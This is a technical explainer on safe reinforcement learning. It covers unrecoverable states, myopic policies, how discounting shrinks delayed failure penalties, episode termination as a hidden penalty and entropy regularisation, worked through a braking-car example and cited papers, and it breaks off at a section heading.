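# Myopic and unrecoverable policies in safe reinforcement learning

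## States that are still safe but from which failure cannot be avoided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also respect safety constraints, such as a robot not striking a person or a car not hitting a wall. These constraints are harder to meet because harm often occurs many steps after the decision that caused it. A policy is myopic if it avoids violations in the next few steps but gives too little weight to later ones. It may lead the agent into a state where no violation has occurred yet but no action can prevent one, or it may fail to act while the agent can still escape.

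### Rewards, costs and constraints

Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state (for a car, its position and speed) and takes an action (how hard to brake). The dynamics of the environment then produce the next state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected return

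$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Discounting shrinks late penalties just as it shrinks late rewards. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards.

A designer can put safety into this scheme by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a violation occurs. Alternatively the designer keeps a separate signal, the cost, which is usually 1 at a violating step and 0 at every other step. With a separate cost the problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP: maximise expected reward while keeping expected total cost under a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write one of the most popular versions as

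$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \xi,$$

where π is the policy, V_r the expected discounted sum of rewards, V_c the same kind of sum over costs, and ξ the limit. They review seven formulations in all, some of which limit an average over runs while others limit every run or every single step. Penalties and cost limits meet again in practice, since many CMDP algorithms turn the limit into a penalty during training and keep adjusting its weight, the Lagrange multiplier.

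### A car that can no longer stop

A failure state is a state the agent must never enter, such as a collision. Avoiding failure states one step at a time is not enough. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that this rule may become impossible to obey, because there may be states that have not failed yet but from which every policy leads to failure within finite time. These states are called unrecoverable. A state is recoverable if at least one policy starting from it avoids failure forever.

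A car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. Its controller sets the brakes every 0.1 s, and a failure means reaching the wall while still moving. The car needs v²/(2·5) metres to stop from speed v, or 40 m at 20 m/s, so it can still stop if it brakes fully from 40 m away. If it instead holds its speed for another half second, it is 30 m from the wall and can no longer avoid a collision, though it has hit nothing and a cost that counts collisions is still zero. With full braking from there, it reaches the wall 2 s, or 20 control steps, later at 10 m/s. Any gentler braking leads to an earlier and harder collision.

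This car can recover from a state with distance d and speed v when v² ≤ 2·5·d. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses the same inequality in its emergency-braking task to define the region from which training runs start. Because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, the car needs 10 m at 10 m/s but 40 m at 20 m/s. A system that can stop instantly has no safe states from which a collision is unavoidable. LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* explains that, for systems without momentum or other drift, the "region of inevitable collision" shrinks to the obstacles themselves. The same section excludes the case of a car that cannot reverse out of a blind alley, because the car, though trapped, can avoid failure by standing still indefinitely.

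The time to failure is the number of steps between entering an unrecoverable state and failing. It depends partly on the policy. A car 30 m from the wall hits it after 15 steps if it holds 20 m/s, and after 20 if it brakes fully. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) removes this dependence by calling a state k-irrecoverable if the system will enter a failure state within k steps whatever the controller does. The car at 30 m is 20-irrecoverable. For many physical systems, k has an upper limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates this with a car approaching a pedestrian, where a planner never has to look further ahead than the time the car needs to stop. For the car above, that is 4 s, or 40 steps. The paper's safety guarantee requires assuming such a limit, which does not exist for every system. For example, a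 slow leak may take arbitrarily long to empty a sealed tank.

### Working backwards from the failure states

The designer of a system can usually list its failure states, but the unrecoverable ones depend on the dynamics and have to be worked out. With known dynamics, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, do this by a backward recursion. Start with the set of failure states. Then go through the states outside the set and add each one for which every available action may lead into the set. Repeat with the enlarged set. Xiong and colleagues number the sets by the steps of an episode, counting down from the last; if one numbers them by rounds instead, the rule is

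$$U_0 = \text{failure states}, \qquad U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \{\, s : \Delta(s,a) \cap U_k \neq \emptyset \text{ for every action } a \,\},$$

where Δ(s,a) is the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s. When a round adds nothing new, the computation has finished.

For the car, only full braking needs to be checked, because if it leads into the set, every weaker action does too. The first round adds the states from which the car hits the wall within 0.1 s even under full braking. At 20 m/s, these are the states up to about 2 m from the wall. After k rounds, the set at this speed extends to 2k − 0.025k² metres from the wall.

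| Rounds completed | Distances in the set for a car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 2.0 m |
| 5 | up to 9.4 m |
| 10 | up to 17.5 m |
| 20 | up to 30 m |
| 40 | anything below 40 m |

The state at 30 m joins the set in round 20, which matches its time to failure under full braking. The boundary at this speed stops moving after round 40, when it matches the stopping distance. The recursion also gives the safe actions in each state outside the set, which are the actions that cannot lead into it. An agent that starts outside the set and takes only safe actions never fails.

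The words "may lead" matter when the dynamics are random. If every action on an icy road has a one-in-a-million risk of sliding the car into the wall, the state is in the set, even though a careful driver would almost always survive. The recursion therefore finds the states from which no policy can guarantee safety, which is a larger set than the states from which failure is certain. In a deterministic problem like the braking car, the two sets are the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a less strict criterion, "ε-recoverable" states, from which recovery succeeds with high probability.

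Whether failure can be avoided also depends on what one assumes about other agents. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) computes the states from which a robot car cannot avoid hitting a car with a human driver. This set is largest when the human is assumed to be able to do anything the car is physically capable of, and smaller when a prediction, such as a left turn, limits what the human is expected to do. A smaller set leaves the robot car more room to maneuver, but its safety then depends on the prediction being right.

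This calculation is small for the car, which has only two state variables. However, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that exact methods of this family lay a grid over the state space, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This is the main reason researchers try to learn the recoverable set from data.

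### Early history and the many names

The idea is older than safe reinforcement learning, and several fields arrived at it separately. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, which began in 1976 and is the subject of his book *Viability Theory* (1991). It studies systems, including those in biology, economics and engineering, that must never break certain constraints as they evolve. The basic problem is to find the viability kernel, the set of starting states from which at least one evolution respects the constraints forever. In robotics, Fraichard and Asama introduced the complementary notion in *Inevitable collision states* (2004), which describes states from which a robot eventually collides with an obstacle no matter what trajectory it follows.

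*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) brought the distinction into reinforcement learning. The paper deals with industrial plants, where random exploration can wreck the equipment. It defines a transition as fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state as supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from it. A critical state is still recoverable but has at least one fatal or supercritical action.

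Their test problem was a simplified gas turbine, in which more fuel gives more power but also increases a damaging vibration called humming. The controller can change fuel by only 0.05 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the humming keeps growing while fuel stays above 0.5. Hans and colleagues remark that many states that look safe by their current reward are supercritical, meaning that failure can no longer be avoided. For example, under their equations, arriving at fuel 0.9 and humming 1.0 gives a reward of about 3.2, nearly three times the best policy's average of 1.166. But from there, even if the controller cuts fuel at every step, the humming climbs to about 8.9 and the sixth transition is fatal.

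A few years later, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) set a stricter requirement than recoverability. As Wachi and colleagues recount, their algorithm had to preserve the agent's ability to return to its safe starting state. Standard exploration methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false wherever an accident is permanent. The car in the blind alley would be in a recoverable state but would not meet this stricter requirement.

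| Field | Recoverable states | Unrecoverable states |
|---|---|---|
| Viability theory | viability kernel | complement of the viability kernel |
| Control theory | maximum control invariant set within the constraints | infinite-horizon backward reachable tube of the failure states |
| Robot motion planning | (no settled name) | inevitable collision states, region of inevitable collision |
| Reinforcement learning | largest feasible set, maximum endlessly feasible region | irrecoverable, supercritical or potentially unsafe states, dead ends |

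Several names in the right-hand column also include the failure states themselves. The word "safe" causes more confusion because papers define it differently. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* uses X_safe for only the states from which some controller can avoid failure indefinitely. The 2026 shielding paper uses the same symbol for all states inside a box of permitted values, and its illustration shows an irrecoverable run that starts inside that box. Hans and colleagues exclude critical states as well as irrecoverable ones from "safe", so their term covers fewer states than "recoverable" does. A claim that an agent "stayed in the safe set" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set is meant.

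### Entering danger and failing to leave it

A policy can crash the braking car in two different ways, and they call for different tests.

A myopic policy can itself lead to an unrecoverable state. Suppose a car is heading toward a wall, the reward grows with speed, and the policy brakes only when the car would otherwise hit the wall within five steps. At 20 m/s, the car covers 10 m in five steps. It therefore holds its speed until it is 10 m from the wall, then brakes with full force and hits the wall at about 17 m/s. To avoid the crash, it would have had to start braking at least 1.5 s earlier.

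A policy can also fail to recover while recovery is still possible. Suppose a lorry ahead turns off and reveals the wall 45 m away, with the car travelling at 20 m/s. Full braking would stop the car with 5 m to spare. But this policy was trained only on gentle stops, so it brakes immediately at just 3 m/s² and needs 67 m to stop. After about 0.7 s even full braking would no longer save the car, and it hits the wall at about 11 m/s. Like any run that begins in a recoverable state and ends in failure, this one passes through unrecoverable states. An ordinary test that starts every car 200 m from the wall would detect the policy that brakes too late but could easily miss the one that brakes too gently. To detect the second policy, an evaluator has to start the car in states that are dangerous but still recoverable.

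A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. Yang and colleagues prove that this set lies inside the largest feasible set, which contains the states from which at least one policy never violates it. At 20 m/s, the gentle braker's feasible set begins at 67 m and the largest feasible set begins at 40 m. Between those distances, the gentle braker will crash even though another policy could avoid it.

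Yang and colleagues trace such failures to badly designed constraints and badly trained policies, and show both in their own braking task, which uses 0.1 s steps and a stronger brake of 10 m/s². To show the first cause, they use a model predictive controller, which repeatedly solves for the best plan over a short horizon, applies the first action, and plans again. When its constraint covered too few future steps, some runs that began in recoverable states ended in a crash, because the early plans met the constraint but carried the car into states from which no later plan could meet it. With a longer horizon, more of the starting states became safe. To show the second cause, they train a reinforcement learning policy under a constraint that accounts for the whole future. After 50 training steps, the policy still let the car leave the recoverable region and eventually collide; after 10,000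 steps, the run stayed inside. Each cause does not correspond to just one of the two faults, since an undertrained policy can commit either. With only two state variables, the task illustrates these causes more than it tests them, but it does show that better optimisation cannot fix a constraint that covers too few steps, and that a policy can fail even under a sound constraint if it has not learned to meet it.

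### Rare signals and late signals

Both faults are easier to train away when the safety signal is frequent and prompt, but it is often sparse and delayed. A sparse signal is zero almost everywhere, so most runs give no information about which actions are dangerous. A signal is delayed when many steps separate a decision from the harm it leads to. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome, notes that the literature often confuses sparsity with delay and stresses that they differ substantially. With delay, actions may affect outcomes all the time, only late, whereas with sparsity the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, except in rare instances.

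The car can have either problem without the other. On a training ground where every run heads for the wall at 20 m/s, an untrained policy collides constantly, so costs are plentiful. But suppose the policy starts to brake fully at 30 m. Between the mistake and the collision lie 20 steps of correct braking, and most credit-assignment methods, according to the survey, lean on recency: they give the most blame to whatever happened last. The braking gets the blame, when the fault lay in not braking sooner. The survey separates delays in which later actions still decide the outcome from delays in which they hardly matter, and an unrecoverable state produces the latter kind. Nothing the car does there changes whether it fails. (Braking does soften the impact, but a cost of 1 per collision does not record that.)

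Now suppose the car moves at 1 m/s, where it can stop within 10 cm and two steps, and an obstacle appears on one trip in ten thousand. Each collision follows almost directly from the action that caused it, so the cause is easy to identify, but there are very few collisions to learn from. Replaying them more often during training would help this slow car a good deal. It would help the fast car much less, because each replayed collision would still include 20 steps of braking that did not cause it.

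## How discounting makes a delayed failure look cheap

Discounting shrinks a late penalty, so the policy with the largest expected return may take a small gain now and accept a failure later. An agent that learned perfectly from every collision could therefore still choose to crash. When the optimal policy includes a crash, more training does not help, because it only brings the agent closer to that policy.

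### When the risk pays

Suppose an agent in a recoverable state can choose between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action earns extra return G, measured at the moment of choice, and leads into an unrecoverable state. Failure follows T steps after the choice and costs a penalty p. After discounting, that penalty weighs only γ^T p when the agent chooses. The optimal policy takes the risk whenever

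$$G > \gamma^T p.$$

To deter the agent, the penalty has to exceed G/γ^T. For a gain of G = 10, this comes to:

| Discount factor | Failure 20 steps later | Failure 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 12.2 | 27.3 |
| γ = 0.9 | 82 | 376,000 |

A designer who sets the penalty at 100, ten times the gain, deters the agent in three of these four cases. In the fourth, discounting multiplies the penalty by less than 0.003 when the agent chooses, so the agent accepts the crash. By a common rule of thumb, an agent's horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. The penalty needed to deter the agent becomes absurdly large when the failure lies many horizons away.

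T counts steps, not seconds, so speeding up the controller without changing γ makes the agent more short-sighted. For the braking car 30 m from the wall, the 20 steps to failure last 2 s. If an engineer changes the controller to make one decision every 0.01 s and leaves γ at 0.99, the same 2 s become 200 steps, and the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of 10 rises from 12.2 to about 75.

If failure follows only with probability q, the penalty's weight shrinks further, to qγ^T p. A 1% chance of failure multiplies every figure in the table by 100. Delay also reduces the penalty's weight. With γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 100, a crash 15 steps away weighs 20.6 and a crash 20 steps away weighs 12.2, so the discounted penalty for entering an unrecoverable state is smaller if the agent can delay the inevitable failure.

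### How large the penalty has to be

Massiani and colleagues worked out a sufficient penalty for any deterministic system in which every unrecoverable state leads to failure within some fixed number of steps, T_f, whatever the policy does. Without this bound, an agent might postpone an inevitable failure for so long that any given penalty is discounted to almost nothing. For the braking car with a top speed of 20 m/s, T_f is 40 steps, the time the car needs to stop.

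Their threshold for systems that move in discrete steps is

$$p^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{leave}}-r_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right].$$

R_U is the largest reward available in any unrecoverable state. The fraction beside it is the sum of the discount weights over T_f + 1 steps, so the product is an upper bound on the reward the agent can collect on its way to failure. The middle term covers the fatal step, and it is divided by γ because that step comes one step before the others. In that term, r_leave is the largest reward for an action that does not lead to a recoverable state, and r_stay is the smallest reward for an action that does. V_min is the value of the worst recoverable state under the best safe policy, which is the least the agent could have had by staying safe. The bracket is a worst-case version of the gain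 G, and the factor 1/γ^{T_f} undoes the discount as before.

Suppose the car's reward at each step is its speed divided by 20, so it earns 1 at top speed and 0 at rest. Then R_U and r_leave are 1, r_stay is 0, and V_min is 0, since a car standing at the wall earns nothing more. The threshold is about 52 for γ = 0.99, about 743 for γ = 0.9 and more than four trillion for γ = 0.5. These penalties are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work, because the formula combines the largest reward with the longest survival and no doomed car can have both. At 20 m/s it earns full reward but hits the wall within 20 steps, and to last 40 steps it has to brake and earn less.

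A finite penalty p is always enough to make an exact optimiser safe. From an unrecoverable state, every run fails within T_f steps, so each unit added to p lowers that state's value by at least γ^{T_f}. From a recoverable state, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the state's value cannot fall below the best safe policy's return. Once p is large enough, leaving the recoverable set is therefore worse than staying in it, whatever the state. Every optimal policy is then safe, and Massiani and colleagues prove that its return also matches that of the best safe policy. In theory, p can never be too large, because raising it further only lowers the value of states that the policy never enters.

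The penalty threshold grows exponentially with the ratio of the time to failure to the agent's horizon. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this in continuous time with a robot that drives at speed 0.2 on a shelf of length 1. It earns −1 per unit of time on the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end and +1 per unit of time while it falls off the near edge, so the reward favours falling. They measure the agent's horizon by τ, the time after which a reward keeps about 37% of its weight. With τ = 1 and a fall that lasts 1 unit of time, their formula requires a penalty above 4.4. The threshold rises to 295 if the fall lasts 5 units, and to about 44,000 if it lasts 10.

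A designer can also lengthen the agent's horizon by moving the discount factor closer to 1. For the fall that lasts 1 unit, the required penalty drops from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.4 at τ = 1. It then rises slightly, to 5.4 at τ = 10, because a far-sighted agent gives more weight to the negative rewards it will collect while it crosses the shelf. The discount factor also determines which behaviour is best for the task, so the designer cannot choose it for safety alone.

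The task reward matters as much as the discount. Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest safe penalty for several rewards, using a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the satellite earned 1 at its target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111 because some doomed states also earned reward. A reward that instead subtracted 1 per step for high speed, and a further amount for thrust, required a penalty of 136 because it made some recoverable states unattractive.

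Placing the penalty earlier also helps. If one bad event leads inevitably to another, Massiani and colleagues advise penalising whichever comes first. For the robot, this means a penalty at the edge of the shelf rather than at the floor. For the car, it means a penalty as soon as the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the wall, which would remove the exponential factor. But the designer then has to know where the recoverable set ends, which is the hard part for most systems.

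Many smooth models of motion violate the assumption of a bounded time to failure, because a system that starts just outside the recoverable set can take arbitrarily long to fail. A standard model of two-legged walking has states from which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues argue that this is a defect of the model, since calculations for the same and similar walkers show that whenever a fall is avoidable, the walker can stop in two steps. The argument is persuasive for walking, but it has to be made again for each new system.

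### What changes when some risk is allowed

The theorem applies when the permitted risk is exactly zero. Massiani and colleagues show with a two-state example that it fails when the designer allows a little risk. The agent starts in a safe state, and only its first choice counts. It can stay and earn 0, or leave and earn 1. Leaving leads to the failure state, and the penalty p arrives one step after the reward. The discount factor is 0.1, and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01.

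If the agent leaves with probability θ, its discounted risk is 0.1θ, so a 1% limit on discounted risk allows θ up to 0.1, which permits failure in one run out of ten. Leaving earns a reward, so the best permitted policy leaves exactly 10% of the time.

No penalty reliably produces this policy. The return from leaving is proportional to 1 − 0.1p. If p is below 10, the return is positive and the optimal agent always leaves, and if p is above 10, it is negative and the agent never leaves. At p = 10, the return is zero whether the agent stays or leaves, so every value of θ is equally good. The desired policy is then optimal, but so are the policy that never takes the permitted risk and the policy that always fails.

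This result is consistent with the duality theorem for constrained problems, under which some penalty makes the constrained optimum optimal for the penalised problem too. The penalised problem may also have other optima, and a learning algorithm may converge to any of them. The difficulty disappears when no risk is permitted, because the agent can stay within the recoverable set and maximise reward there. Zero risk is impossible in many real systems, such as the car on the icy road, and Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure in those systems would worsen the policy.

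### Why not use a huge penalty

Under exact optimisation, larger penalties do no harm, so p could be set at a million without considering T_f. Trained agents only approximate exact optimisation, so a penalty that large may cause problems in practice.

Massiani and colleagues name two practical drawbacks of a very large penalty. It can hinder exploration, because an agent that has received the penalty a few times may avoid every state near the danger, including states it has to cross to do its task. It can also make the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that a small percentage error in one quantity can hide differences in another. If a neural network has to predict values near −376,000 for crashes and differences of about 10 between ordinary actions, a 1% error on the crashes is hundreds of times larger than the differences that guide the task. Their proof also requires the values inside and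 outside the recoverable set to be independent, but when a network adjusts its estimate for one state, it changes its estimates for others. They say it is still an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such approximate agents.

*RLVP* (2026), which combines penalties on the steps taken with rewards for the outcome, reports that task success fell to zero for every random seed when the agent learned from the penalties alone. This happened because the policy drifted into behaviour that incurred no penalty and achieved nothing. This "inaction trap" is an extreme case, since a large penalty normally comes with some task reward, but a penalty much larger than the reward pushes training in the same direction.

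A designer could go further and treat the penalty as infinite, so that no amount of reward can outweigh a violation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes such an agent, which has one value function for reward and another for violations. The agent first keeps only the actions with the best violation value, then chooses among them by reward. This is partly meant to stop distant but inevitable violations from losing weight. The designer no longer has to choose p, but the agent still has to estimate violation values accurately. If those values were discounted with γ = 0.9, a certain failure 100 steps away would differ from no failure by less than 0.00003, which is far smaller than the error in most learned estimates.

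The practical advice that follows is to look for the smallest penalty that works. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn this into a method. They consider undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. This definition allows for randomness, which the theorem in *Safe Value Functions* leaves out. The reward they assign to unsafe states is

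$$\bar R = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\},$$

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of a run, taken over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. To find it, one compares each pair of policies from the state where their chances differ most, and takes the smallest of these differences.

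In one example, an agent moves along a chain of four states, with a penalty of 1 for every step. Without randomness, it can reach the unsafe state in one step or the goal in two. If the penalty for the unsafe state is also 1, the optimal policy goes straight there, but any penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice. If the last step to the goal sometimes fails, the agent accumulates more step penalties while it waits, so the penalty for the unsafe state has to grow with the expected wait. Because nothing is discounted, it grows in proportion to the length of the run. The exponential growth in the earlier formulas comes from discounting alone.

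The penalty makes more sense as one that suffices for every task reward in the given range than as the exact minimum for a particular task. The paper claims that, whatever the task reward, any harsher penalty makes every optimal policy safe and any milder one makes every optimal policy unsafe. The claim about milder penalties is false. For example, suppose task rewards range from 0 to 1 and a single state has a safe exit worth 1 and an unsafe exit. The formula sets the unsafe exit at −1, but every optimal policy already takes the safe exit when the unsafe one is set at −0.5. Read literally, the definition of C also gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe.

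D and C are too hard to estimate in practice, so the agent uses a shortcut that assumes C = 1. During training, it records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest values its value function has predicted. The penalty is the lowest predicted value minus the highest, or the lowest reward if that is lower. This penalty replaces the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. All four records start at zero, so the penalty starts small and grows as the range of recorded rewards and values widens. In a random environment, accidental failures lower the predicted values, which gradually makes the penalty larger.

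Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method in a small grid with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed training, while the learned penalty balanced safety and training speed well. They then used a harder version of a task from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robots that move among hazards, in which any collision ended the run with a reward of −1. Over ten training runs, their agent failed far less often than one trained on the plain reward and than two that enforced a cost limit of zero. It also earned less reward, partly because the task rewarded the robot for moving towards the goal and the safer routes were longer. The comparison favours the learned penalty over a fixed penalty of 1, which was small for this task, but does not show how the method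 would compare with a carefully tuned fixed penalty. It also covers only unsafe states that end the run.

### Ending the episode as a hidden penalty

Many designers set no explicit penalty for failure. They end the training episode when the agent fails, so the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. If it would have earned 1 per step indefinitely, ending the episode works like a penalty of 1/(1−γ), the discounted value of that reward. This is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9.

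Discounting shrinks this hidden penalty when failure is delayed. If failure follows 20 steps after the decision, the lost reward is worth 82 at the time of the decision for γ = 0.99, but only 1.2 for γ = 0.9. The agent with the lower γ places less value on the rewards it would lose after failure, and it also discounts that loss more heavily over the 20-step delay.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proposes ending the episode at the first violation as a general way to enforce constraints. It argues that an agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation because an ideal policy never commits one. This argument is sound for a collision that destroys the car, but weaker for a limit the agent can exceed and then respect again, such as the torque on a robot's joint. As *CaT* ("constraints as terminations", 2024) points out, an agent whose episode always ends when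 it enters the forbidden region learns nothing about how to get out. *CaT* trains legged robots with a milder rule, under which a violation carries a probability of losing all later reward, and that probability is proportional to the size of the violation. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) adopts this rule partly because it applies at every step, so the agent cannot make up for a hard impact with good behaviour elsewhere in the episode. But the rule only responds once a violation has occurred, so a car that can no longer stop keeps its full reward until the collision.

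Ending the episode at failure can encourage failure when rewards are negative. One diagnostic task in *DERAIL* (2020) has three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third, which ends the episode. The best policy never takes this exit if every step earns +1, but takes it at once if every step earns −1. When the exit is a crash, the agent in the second case crashes on purpose to stop the losses. With γ = 0.99, the crash would need a separate penalty of about 100 before an endless run at −1 per step became the better choice. The same effect appears in the threshold p* of Massiani and colleagues, which rises when negative rewards in recoverable states lower V_min.

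Designers often use negative rewards to penalize an agent for energy use, time or distance from a target. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted the return of a balancing task against the parameters of its controller and found that early termination with negative rewards created false optima, where the controller did best by ending the episode quickly. With positive rewards instead of negative ones, or with a bonus for each step survived, termination removed local optima. According to the paper, earlier work underemphasized this danger.

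The milder rule in *CaT* has a subtler version of the problem, which *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes. The rule multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability of termination, so it shrinks penalties along with everything else. Suppose a movement receives a reward of 1 for the task and a penalty of 3 for roughness, a total of −2. If the robot also violates a constraint badly enough to set δ to 1, the total for that step becomes 0, so the violation cancels the roughness penalty. The paper fixes this by making every reward term non-negative, for example by rewarding smooth movement instead of penalizing rough movement, so that a violation can only reduce the return.

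Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put these methods on a common footing. They assign each action in each state a continuation probability σ between 0 and 1, which multiplies both the reward at that step and the discount factor applied to everything after it. The value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a) = \sigma(s,a)\left(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]\right),$$

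where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. With σ = 1 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with σ = 0 it is a hard termination. In their experiments σ equals e^{−λc}, where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the severity. With λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 removes about 18% of the current reward and of all later reward. The simulation itself carries on, so the agent still gets experience of what follows a violation.

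Milosevic and colleagues also explain why a bonus for survival works. In an ordinary endless task, adding a constant η to every reward changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. When a violation cuts off later reward, the agent receives η only until then, so η rewards survival. They prove that η acts as the Lagrange multiplier of a constraint on the probability of surviving to a random horizon, which has a 1 − γ chance of arriving at each step. The three-state task shows why the theory requires non-negative rewards.

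The constraint still discounts distant failures, because the random horizon rarely reaches them. With γ = 0.9, a policy certain to fail at step 44 satisfies a 99% survival requirement, since the horizon reaches that step less than 1% of the time. Milosevic and colleagues state that the constraint averages over time and gives no guarantee for individual steps or actions.

The main experiments trained simulated humans to walk within limits on speed, ground impact, joint torque and muscle use. On the most complex body, with 90 muscles, the method's realism was within two percentage points of an existing specialised method's, and it reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. This is encouraging, but it is based on only three training runs per method. Results were more mixed on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym with limits on total cost. The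 two versions of the method cut violations substantially overall, but in a task where a car presses buttons, one of them either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward, depending on λ. Exceeding a walking limit produces a signal immediately, so these experiments provide little evidence about failures that come long after the decision.

### Safe policies that run along the edge

A sufficient penalty and an exact optimiser still give an agent no reason to keep its distance from danger. Once p exceeds the threshold, the values of recoverable states no longer depend on p, and a state just inside the recoverable set is not penalised for being close to the edge. The braking car, rewarded for speed, would hold 20 m/s until it is exactly 40 m from the wall and then brake with full force. If its brakes respond one control step late, it travels another 2 m and can no longer stop in time.

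Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found that a common training technique counteracts this. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(r_t + \alpha H_t\bigr)\right],$$

where H_t is the entropy of the policy's choice at step t and the temperature α sets the size of the bonus. Entropy is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over many actions. Researchers usually add it to encourage exploration, but it also changes which policy is optimal once training is over.

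A safe policy assigns probability only to safe actions. With n of them available, its entropy is at most ln n, which is 1.39 for four actions, 1.10 for three and 0 for one. States near the edge of the recoverable set tend to have fewer safe actions, so they have a smaller entropy bonus. This also lowers the value of states that lead towards the edge, and the policy shifts towards states that leave it more safe actions later. The car therefore brakes before full braking is the only safe choice.

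The effect appears in a grid world where an agent walks past a cliff to a target and is penalized 1 per step. Its most likely path passes close to the cliff at a low temperature, and is longer and farther from the cliff at higher temperatures. In a second experiment, the agent was rewarded more for holding a pendulum closer to 40°, an angle its motor was too weak to sustain, and penalized 90 for letting it fall past 90°. All the trained policies tilted the pendulum towards the target and stopped before the angle beyond which it could not be recovered, but those trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright. They also withstood considerably stronger random disturbances to their actions, though no policy had been trained with disturbances.

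However, an entropy-regularised policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. *Viability of Future Actions* proves only that a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each fatal action in a recoverable state below any chosen δ > 0. Small risks add up over many steps, and an agent that faces a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps fails in about 63% of runs. The paper therefore recommends using only the most likely action in each state after training, which is safe if the penalty exceeds some finite threshold.

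The penalty also has to rise with the temperature. In the earlier gamble with G = 10, γ = 0.99 and T = 20, a penalty of 20 makes the safe action better by about 6.4. If we ignore the entropy the agent collects later, a policy with only these two actions picks the fatal one about 0.2% of the time at temperature 1 and about 22% of the time at temperature 5. The required penalty also still grows exponentially with the time to failure, so a penalty large enough for a high temperature and a late failure can again cause the numerical trouble described earlier.

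The paper gives experimental evidence that entropy makes policies robust to disturbances and leaves a formal proof to later work. Too much entropy can also keep a policy from doing its task. In a test with a one-legged hopping robot and a penalty of 500 for falling, higher temperatures produced policies that withstood more noise but hopped more slowly. At high temperatures, the robot sometimes learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

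## What limits on expected cost and per-step constraints do not require

A designer who does not know how large a penalty should be can set a limit on expected cost instead and let the training algorithm find the penalty. The limit is easy to interpret, for example as at most one collision per hundred trips. But it applies to the average over episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still enter unrecoverable states on some trips and fail to escape danger on others. Checking a constraint at every step removes the averaging, but may detect danger only when it is too late to avoid it.

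### Training under a cost limit

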